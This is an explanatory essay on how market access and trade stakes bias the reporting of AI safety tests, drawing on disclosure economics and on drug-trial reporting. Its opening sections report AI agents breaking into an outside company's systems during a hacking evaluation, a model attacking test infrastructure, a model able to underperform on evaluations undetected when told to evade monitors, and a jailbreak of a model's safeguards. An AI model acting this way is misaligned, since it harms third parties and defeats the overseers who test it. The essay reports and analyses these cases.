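# How Trade and Market Stakes Affect Honest Reporting of AI Safety Tests

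## What does it mean for a safety test to decide who may sell?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, a model released three days earlier. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to phrase requests that got past some of the model's protections against misuse for hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Access resumed on 1 July, after the government lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

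Regulators have long used safety tests to decide which products may be sold. They require trial results before a medicine goes on sale and emissions figures before they approve a car. AI models became subject to such testing later. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, noted that most of the arrangements for them are still voluntary. In all these industries, test results can affect market access, meaning the permission or practical ability to sell a product in a country or to a class of buyers. The company that wants to sell the product very often runs the test itself, so it has a commercial reason, separate from safety, to care about the result, as do its rivals.

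### What an evaluation measures

An AI model learns its abilities from data, and its developers cannot fully predict what those abilities will be, so they test the model to find out. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In others, called red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. A finding is any result that bears on safety, whether or not anyone reports it.

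OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, include findings about capability, behaviour and safeguards, and the differences between them are important.

A capability result records what a model can do. Some capabilities are dangerous because someone could misuse them to cause serious harm. The usual example is skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

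A behaviour result records what the model tends to do, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a hacking evaluation for OpenAI had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test around the same temptation, with very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. (In the launch announcement two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older model's figure is 48%, for what looks like the same test.)

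The third kind of result concerns safeguards, which stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse, for example, or add a filter that blocks some requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On OpenAI's own collection of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour. It concedes that the industry has no agreed scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

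Readers can easily mistake one kind of test result for another. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so the perfect score describes the model rather than the product on sale. Conversely, a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the capability it unlocks. Anthropic's main defence in June was that the Amazon technique worked but led to help that weaker models already gave freely.

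Safeguards also depend on who runs the model. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers reached it through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can modify them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The safety of such a model therefore depends almost entirely on the tests done before release.

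### Why the developer sees the result first

Until release, a new model usually runs only on computers that its developer controls or rents, and outsiders test it by invitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys the access these outsiders get. They typically have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the model's internal workings. They often lack technical information about the model and about the company's own results. They also have little time. Apollo, an independent testing group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. Charnock and colleagues argue that such limited access leads evaluators to miss some dangerous capabilities and overstate others.

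Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Details of a model's design are trade secrets, and a description of its safeguards would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. But this means that for days or weeks, the seller can be the only one who knows about a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking capability in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. Government agencies and outside safety organisations had yet to test the model. If OpenAI had kept quiet that morning, probably no one outside the company could have contradicted it.

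Once a model is released, customers, competitors and academics can run their own tests. Amazon's researchers reached their result on Fable 5 this way. Before launch, outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### One finding, from test to consequence

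Five steps lie between a model's dangerous capability and any effect on its sales: the decision to test, the test, the write-up, the disclosure and the consequence. The Astra finding went through all five in about four weeks.

A company has a finding to report only if it first decides to run a test. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lists cybersecurity among the risks it tracks, so a hacking evaluation was due. Other companies commit to less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies. Nine set out when or how often the company will run evaluations, and seven commit it to drawing out the model's full abilities when it does.

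A test's result also depends on its design and the effort put into it. OpenAI worried that Astra had encountered the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench during training, which would have inflated its score, so it built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new set, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI also had experts work with the model on a well-defended browser. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer after the browser opened a single file.

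The write-up turns scores into a judgement. OpenAI's top level, "Critical", applies if a model can, among other things, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No benchmark score settles how many systems count as "many". In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra met this level, and on 1 September, after more tests, it wrote that Astra did. The label matters because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, but ties most safeguards for the level below, "High", to release.

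Disclosure means telling a regulator, the affected parties or the public. OpenAI told the public in a blog post in August, a longer account on 1 September and the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations at release. Astra had also used two previously unknown software flaws during the evaluation, and OpenAI began reporting these separately to the software's maintainers.

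As a result, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news on the day of the first announcement. The version that went on sale in September refuses advanced hacking tasks, which OpenAI planned to open to selected defenders later.

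OpenAI took the first four steps itself and bore the consequences of the fifth. With Fable 5, Amazon's researchers chose to test and wrote up what they found, the finding reached the government, and Anthropic bore the consequences. A developer in OpenAI's position can drop or soften a bad result at any step before the last, but a developer in Anthropic's position learns of the result only after others have it.

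### How a result reaches sales

A safety test decides who may sell most directly when a product needs approval before sale. A drug regulator, for example, can refuse approval. AI companies have largely set this requirement for themselves, and nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that it would provide the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work because the model's capabilities had grown so much.

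An export control is a government rule that requires a licence before a technology may reach foreign people or countries. The Fable 5 order was an export control, and the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of its kind. Although the order formally applied only to foreigners, in practice it closed the US market too.

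Governments can also ban a product, forbid their own departments to buy it, or limit who may buy it. In a mild example of the last, the US government asked OpenAI in 2026 to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. This was a request, not a ban, but complying with it means giving up most customers for as long as it lasts.

Finally, a company can lose customers or share value because of a finding even if officials take no further action. Four days into the Fable 5 suspension, an analyst predicted to Fortune (2026) that the fight with the government would hurt Anthropic's future valuation and stock price, and the magazine suggested that foreign customers might switch to models made in their own countries. The repair's effect on customers is more certain. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during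 ordinary programming, which paying users notice.

### Gate, weapon, advertisement

One use of a safety test result is as a gate, where the same rule applies to every seller and any model above a set threshold stays off the market until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Critical level is a gate for OpenAI alone. After its own suspension, Anthropic asked for rules that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

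A test result becomes a weapon when someone uses it against a particular rival or country. Anthropic came close to making this complaint in June, when it argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. The report also invited suspicion because it came from Amazon, which develops its own advanced models but had also put some $8 billion into Anthropic, by Fortune's count. Amazon therefore stood to both gain and lose from the damage to Anthropic. We can't tell from either fact why its researchers ran the test. Similar doubts arise when CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates Chinese models.

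The third use is advertising. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that it acts as its users and makers intend. The announcement includes results from a benchmark of unsafe actions while operating a computer, which OpenAI wrote and ran itself. On this test, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. For the temptation test, OpenAI gave figures only for its own two models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was not encouraged by the drop to zero. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said he suspected that OpenAI had patched specific misbehaviours and left the underlying drives in place.

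Yet the same announcement also contains bad news, which shows that a company can advertise a model and report honestly on it in the same document. Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

The same true finding can be a safety warning, a selling point, or a trade weapon. OpenAI treated Astra's hacking ability as a reason to hold the model back, then listed its perfect ExploitBench score as a selling point at launch. A competitor or a foreign government could cite the same score as a reason to keep Astra off its networks. Calling a finding a weapon is a claim about someone's motives, and the finding may still be correct. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but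 disputed how much it mattered.

A company's motives affect which models it tests and which comparisons it makes. If it tests only its rival's model and publishes a true result, readers may wrongly conclude that its own model is safer. Running the same test on the other models guards against this mistake. Anthropic, which also had a stake in the result, did this with the one working attack in the Amazon report, and all eight of the other models it named could produce the same attack.

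## Why would a company hide a bad result, or avoid finding one?

Buyers and regulators usually know that a seller sees its product's test results before they do. They could protect themselves by assuming that a seller who reports no result has a bad one. If everyone did so, a company would gain nothing by hiding a bad result, and the only law needed would be one against lying. Economists published two versions of this argument in 1981. It is correct under its assumptions, and much of the later theory of disclosure is about what happens when one of them fails.

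### The case against silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie about the number, because anyone can check it afterwards at no cost. But he may leave the box unlabelled, or write something true but vague on it.

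Suppose each box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and at first nobody labels their boxes. Buyers will pay for 50 apples, the average. A seller with 90 apples would be underpaid, so he writes the number on his box, and so does everyone else with more than 50. The unlabelled boxes now hold 25 apples on average, so buyers lower their offer. Sellers with 30 or 40 apples then start labelling too, and the offer drops again. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when the unlabelled boxes are empty. Vague labels fail for the same reason. A seller with seven apples would never write "at least six", so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

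Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for a market that any seller can enter, but he found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist, who has no competitors' labels to worry about. He had new products in mind, because buyers know least about those and their makers often hold a temporary monopoly.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, treats the same situation as a "persuasion game", which can involve a regulated firm and its regulator or a salesman and a customer. The firm holds several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but may not falsify them. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the firm then does best by reporting everything. This holds only if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that something is missing. For example, a regulator who receives nine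 test results can be suspicious about a tenth only if she knows it exists.

### How silence survives

Reporting a result usually takes money or work. A developer that reports a dangerous capability may have to pay for independent checks and remove details that would help an attacker. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983, and it is enough to stop the unravelling early. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 apples leave their boxes blank. Buyers pay for ten apples when a box is blank, because that is the average for the group. A seller with 20 apples would also be left with ten apples' worth after paying for the label. Buyers still treat silence as bad news, but they can no longer tell a mediocre box from an empty one.

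Ronald Dye's 1985 model is more damaging to the argument because it drops the assumption that buyers know whether the seller holds any evidence. If some sellers have never counted their apples, a seller who has counted and found few can leave the box blank and pass for one who hasn't. If half of all sellers have counted, then in this model those who found fewer than about 41 apples stay silent. The cut-off falls to about 24 if 90% have counted, and to about nine if 99% have. A rule that made every seller count would therefore bring out most of the bad results even if reporting stayed voluntary, provided that buyers knew about the rule.

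The same thing happens between companies and their investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) explains that investors assign one average value to every silent company. This overvalues companies that are withholding bad news and undervalues those that have no news to give.

Outsiders to an AI company are in the position of Dye's buyers. METR's comparison showed that not every company commits to a testing schedule, so when a system card contains no result for some danger, outsiders can't tell whether the company found something and left it out or never looked.

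Extreme skepticism is also a lot to expect of ordinary customers. Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* allows for a small fraction of naively optimistic buyers, who always buy as if the product were very safe. These buyers raise profits on both safer and less safe products and weaken the incentive to disclose.

*When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) found that a public signal related to hidden quality can leave buyers knowing less than they would without it. In its laboratory experiment, people disclosed less when the signal was favourable, and those guessing the hidden value gave people who stayed silent the benefit of the doubt. The loss is greatest when the signal is moderately reliable, because it then changes people's minds but is a poor substitute for the missing information. A good score on a well-known benchmark could perhaps make buyers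 less suspicious of a missing safety result in the same way.

### Choosing not to know

Dye's uninformed sellers lack evidence by chance, but a real company decides whether to test, and a duty to publish whatever it finds affects that decision.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, even when testing is free. Without the duty, buyers assume that a silent seller has run the free test and is hiding the result, so he may as well test and publish. With the duty, a silent seller who obeys the law cannot have tested, so he can sell an untested product at the average price, and he may prefer to. Shavell made the more general point in 1994 that firms have more reason to investigate when they are allowed to keep what they find to themselves.

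Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that doesn't know how much harm its product will do and can pay to find out. The firm's profit when buyers know the harm h is π(h), which falls as h rises. If the firm must disclose what it finds, testing is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to it, where E means the average over all possible results. This is the average profit when everyone learns the true harm, minus the profit when everyone assumes average harm. The difference is positive because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price.

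Testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. First, a firm with a bad result can hide it and sell at the price that buyers offer to silent firms. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding on the coattails of those that don't know their own risk. Second, a firm that hasn't tested does worse than it would under a mandatory rule, because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

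Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure tells buyers everything firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, and they share good news they would not otherwise have looked for. In this model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure comes entirely from that extra good news, because firms withhold the extra bad results that could have warned buyers. However, Polinsky and Shavell treat the harm as fixed. A company that privately learned of a flaw might repair it, so even an unpublished test could do some good.

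Firms may test too little even when they have no wish to hide results. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, testing under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, because buyers keep part of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell note that the dilemma would disappear if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, because it could then require disclosure as well. Regulators do require some tests, but they know too little about the products to specify all the useful ones.

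The effect of an approval requirement is less predictable. *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* (Friehe and Schulte, 2024) examines such a requirement combined with liability for harm. A firm that does not bear the full cost of the harm may investigate the risk too little, but under other conditions it may investigate more than is worthwhile. Friehe and Schulte published another paper in 2026 on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect the decision to test.

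### A worked example

Suppose a developer has found a dangerous flaw in a model it is about to sell. If it reports the flaw, it loses market access worth L = 100. If it hides the flaw, outsiders discover it with probability d, in which case the developer loses the same 100 for the flaw plus a concealment penalty F for hiding it.

A company that reports a flaw loses the market, worth L. If it hides the flaw, it loses d(L + F) on average, where d is the chance that outsiders discover the flaw and F is the penalty for hiding it. Reporting therefore pays only if F is at least L(1 − d)/d. For a market worth 100, a penalty of 100 is enough if outsiders would discover half of all hidden flaws (d = 0.5). If they would discover only one in ten (d = 0.1), the penalty has to be 900. A court might hesitate to impose a penalty nine times the value of the market, and a young company might be unable to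 pay it.

A regulator can also reduce what a developer loses by reporting. For example, a developer that comes forward might keep selling with an extra safeguard and lose only 20, while one whose hidden result comes out would still lose the full 100. With d = 0.1, a penalty of 100 is now enough, because the expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × (100 + 100) = 20, equal to the loss from reporting.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell applied the same logic in 1994 to people who report their own offences. An offender who reports himself should pay slightly less than he could expect to pay, on average, if he kept quiet. He then has a reason to report, the law deters him about as much as before, and the authorities save the cost of investigating him.

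Before running the test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of a bad finding, and the law does not punish ignorance. If it skips the test, it loses only if the flaw exists and outsiders discover it, so its average loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. The table compares this with the other choices, using the smallest penalty under each rule that makes the expected loss from reporting no greater than the loss from hiding.

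| Choice | Full ban (reporting costs 100, F = 900) | Milder rule (reporting costs 20, F = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | 2 | 2 |
| Testing and reporting a bad finding | 20 | 4 |
| Testing and hiding a bad finding | 20 | 4 |

Under both rules, the developer does best by not testing. The concealment penalty discourages a developer from hiding a bad result, but it also makes having one riskier. Without any penalty, testing and hiding would cost 2, the same as not testing, so the developer might have tested. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) reaches a similar result in a model where the authorities may detect and fine a firm that conceals information. In that model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to search for less information.

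The milder rule is much easier to fix. If outsiders could find one flaw in five instead of one in ten, not testing would cost 4, the same as testing and reporting. Under the full ban, not testing stays cheaper unless outsiders are certain to find every flaw. A regulator that could reliably tell whether the developer had run the test could also fine it for skipping. To make testing the cheaper choice, the fine would have to exceed 2 under the milder rule and 18 under the ban.

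The example leaves out the money and time that tests take, which make skipping them even more attractive. But it also leaves out that a developer that finds a flaw early can often fix it. If a fix costs 5 and leaves nothing to report or lose, testing costs only 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, and the developer tests under either rule. The same is true of any fix that costs less than 10. Fixable flaws are therefore much less of a problem than flaws that nobody knows how to repair or that come with the model's most valuable abilities. The example also ignores the value of a good result as advertising.

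The probability d isn't really fixed either. A test leaves documents, and employees who have read them, so a flaw the company hides is probably more likely to come out than one it never found. This gives the company another reason not to test. Finally, the example counts only the developer's losses, not the harm to everyone else.

### When a warning helps a rival

Unlike a jailbreak, which embarrasses the developer, a dangerous capability is also a technical achievement. A developer that truthfully warns the public about one may reveal to competitors that it is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem and opens with the example of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

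In the model, one laboratory has evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can take precautions, such as patching software. A rival laboratory also sees the warning and either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its research, and speeding up makes an accident more likely. The warning proves that the danger is real but gives no performance figures, so the rival has to infer the rest.

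Ding makes three assumptions about what a rival infers from a warning and how it reacts. Advanced laboratories come across dangerous capabilities more often, so a warning is a sign that the sender is ahead. The rival gains more from rushing when the sender is ahead, because there is a lead worth closing while the market is still open. And an advanced laboratory loses more than a less advanced one when the rival rushes. Each laboratory also has its own cost of reporting, which nobody else can see.

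In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival prefers to rush if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60%. If every laboratory with a finding reported it, the rival would rush after each warning. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so a larger share of them keep quiet, which makes a warning weaker evidence of a lead. In equilibrium, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent, and it rushes after about 61% of warnings. With a gross return to reporting of 4, in the model's arbitrary units, 18% of the advanced laboratories with a finding report it, compared with 28% of the others.

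One remedy is to reward companies that report, with money, good publicity or legal protection. In Ding's model, a larger reward brings out more warnings but also makes the rival rush after a larger share of them. When the return to reporting is 4, public warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points compared with a world without warnings. If a larger reward raises the return to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others report, the rival rushes after every warning, and the warnings raise the chance of an accident by 0.077 points. Until the rival always rushes, an official who checked only how accurate the warnings were and how advanced their senders were would see no change as the reward grew.

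A small reward still helps in this illustration. Warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.020 points without a reward and by 0.039 with the best one, worth about 1.7. Warnings without a reward always reduce the risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory whose only gain is a lower risk of accident will not publish a warning that raises it. A confidential channel, which also lets laboratories warn defenders without the rival knowing, reduces the risk much more. Some of the advanced laboratories use it, and the rival rushes after only 8% of the remaining public warnings. At the return of 4, the channel increases the reduction in accident risk more than sixfold, to 0.159 points.

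Ding chose these numbers to show how the mechanism works and did not estimate them from data. The direction of the result depends on whether the rival can still catch up. If the lead were unbeatable, a warning would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to publish. Real announcements also tend to include benchmark scores, so competitors don't need to infer much. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

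Evidence from medical devices shows that companies do respond to competitors' bad results, though in this case by innovating less. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption from public reporting for some types of device and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had withheld. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) finds that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mainly because of what firms learned about competitors' products. Firms probably see a report that a device has injured patients more as a sign of a hazard in the whole product line than as an opportunity to pursue. Safeguard failures in AI may resemble these reports more than they resemble the dangerous capabilities in Ding's model.

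### Six ways to distort a result

A company under these pressures can keep a bad result from doing damage in several ways, most of which don't involve lying. These arise at successive stages of the work, from deciding whether to test to publishing the results.

1. Not testing. This is the cheapest choice in the worked example, and it leaves nothing for an investigator to find.
2. Testing weakly. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, Polinsky and Shavell note, but not for a heavier one. A developer can likewise make a few half-hearted attempts to draw out an ability and record that it saw none.
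3. Tuning to the test. The developer trains or adjusts the model until it does well on the known tasks, whether or not it has become safer anywhere else.
4. Selective reporting. The developer runs ten tests and publishes the best seven, or runs one test several times and publishes the best score.
5. Relabelling. The result appears, but under a milder name. A "critical" capability becomes a "high" one, or a broad jailbreak becomes a narrow one.
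6. Delay. The developer reports the result accurately after the launch, the contract or the vote that it could have affected.

Grossman's argument against silence relied on a law against lying, but such a law would not cover most of the practices on this list. A company that skips a test, for example, makes no statement. Relabelling comes closest to lying, but the company can usually defend its choice as a judgement because many of the categories are loosely defined.

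Tuning is hard to detect because the published score is real. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six AI developers compete over 40 rounds for 51 groups of customers. The developers never learn exactly which abilities each benchmark rewards, but they can estimate this from their scores and invest accordingly, so scores can rise without customers becoming more satisfied. When the evaluator kept the test questions and their weighting secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it does not measure the size of the effect in the real market.

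Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't remove the incentive to hide or avoid bad results if the developer pays the evaluator. Dave and colleagues list such payment among the conflicts of interest that evaluators face. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

### Why market consequences may still be worth having

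The prospect of losing sales also gives companies a reason to make their products safe in the first place. If regulators stopped attaching market consequences to test results, companies could report the results freely, but that reason would be weaker.

In the worked example, suppose the developer could invest in safety and halve the chance of a flaw, from 20% to 10%. If it always tests and reports, the investment is worth 10 to it under a full ban, because it avoids a loss of 100 one time in ten. Under the milder rule, the same investment is worth only 2. A regulator who encourages honesty by reducing the loss from reporting a flaw therefore also reduces the developer's incentive to prevent flaws.

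A ban has this effect only if companies can't avoid it. With no concealment penalty, the developer hides the flaw and expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 instead of 100, so the investment is worth only 1. It is also worth 1 if the developer doesn't test. A ban that companies can easily evade therefore deters less than a mild rule that they obey. The strongest deterrent in the example combines the ban with compulsory tests and a heavy concealment penalty, and it requires a regulator that can enforce all three.

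Business customers can create some of the pressure for safety without any regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its AI as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of safer AI. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

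A legislator could also tie a firm's costs to the harm its product causes rather than to what it reports. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers then have no reason to worry about the risk, because the firm will compensate them, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm also has a reason to find out how dangerous its product is, since that determines its costs and the price it should charge.

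This works only for harms that a company can pay for and that victims can trace back to it. Tsoy's model likewise covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. If a misused AI model caused damage far beyond its developer's assets, the developer would bear only a fraction of the cost, and neither lawsuits nor departing customers could make it bear the rest. The case for controlling market access before release is stronger for dangers of that size, even though such controls give developers a reason to hide what they find.

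## What did commercial stakes do to the reporting of drug trials?

Drug companies have worked under controls of this kind for decades. To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides mainly on the results of trials the company pays for. Before each trial starts, the company files a plan, called the protocol, that names the method of analysis and the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds. Afterwards the company must report that outcome, analysed in that way, and give the FDA's statisticians the raw data to check. It therefore can't drop a failed trial from its application or switch to a more flattering outcome after seeing the results. However, doctors mostly read about trials in medical journals, and investors read press releases. For a long time companies had wide freedom over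 what they put in either.

### What doctors read about antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how far journal articles on antidepressant trials differed from the FDA's reviews of them. Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA. The team obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer. The FDA had judged a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome. It judged other trials negative or questionable. A trial could be questionable if, for example, the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

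| FDA's verdict | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. In the FDA's files, 51% were positive.

The misreporting of the 11 trials in the third column is the hardest for a reader to catch. In each trial, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, but the article presented a different, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome. The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, on a standard scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The exaggeration ranged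 from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the study does not show that the FDA was wrong to approve them. It also can't establish how many of the missing papers the companies never wrote and how many the journals rejected. The FDA already had the results, so a company gained nothing with the agency by keeping a failed trial out of the journals. If the company had a commercial motive, it was to impress the doctors who would prescribe the drug. These trials measured benefit, not harm, but a doctor who overestimates a drug's benefit will accept more risk from it.

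Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the other 15 (47%) in agreement with the FDA, compared with 11% for the older drugs, though that figure was counted slightly differently. The journals exaggerated the benefit half as much as before, and not at all when the researchers included only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved.

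Six of the remaining eight trials never reached a journal, and five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone. The other two trials tested desvenlafaxine, and both failed. Their sponsor published them in a single article that pooled the results and used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The abstract featured that result, while the separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

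For the two newest drugs, the journal articles matched the FDA's conclusions on every trial. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of it anyway. Four drugs are also too few to represent the whole industry.

### Letters that only the company saw

When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that sets out what is wrong with the application. For decades it treated these letters as confidential, so investors and patients depended on the company's account.

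Lurie and colleagues (2015), several of whom worked at the FDA, compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the press releases that followed in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*. They divided the letters into 687 statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or efficacy, and in 13 of those cases no press release mentioned this. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had received the drug, and only one press release mentioned this. Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, pointed out that no company published the letter itself.

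Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who write about the FDA, sharply criticised the study in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* for counting every statement equally, whether or not it would matter to an investor. They also noted that the FDA had wanted to publish the letters since at least 2010, partly because it was frustrated at having to stay silent while companies blamed it for rejections. The first objection is a good reason not to read too much into the 14%, since a letter can include minor complaints, but it is a much less convincing defence of leaving out deaths. The second point is fair, and it applies equally to a later FDA study with a similar result. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, looked at 103 letters in which the agency declined to review an application. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters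 and 5% of the reasons in them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. In September it released another 89 and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them, with trade secrets blacked out. Until then, a company could receive a rejection, fix the problems and apply again without the public knowing. According to Hogan Lovells' *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*, in roughly two dozen cases the letter was the first public sign that an application existed.

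Prompt publication raises the chance that outsiders discover a hidden result, *d* in the worked example, almost to one. It also makes concealment easier to penalize. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned companies that investors could cite any discrepancy between a press release and the letter in a lawsuit. Companies seem to have responded. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* found them more forthcoming, and Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. This is still an impression, since one of the analysts, Ritu Baral, had not yet seen the effect formally measured, and nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's count.

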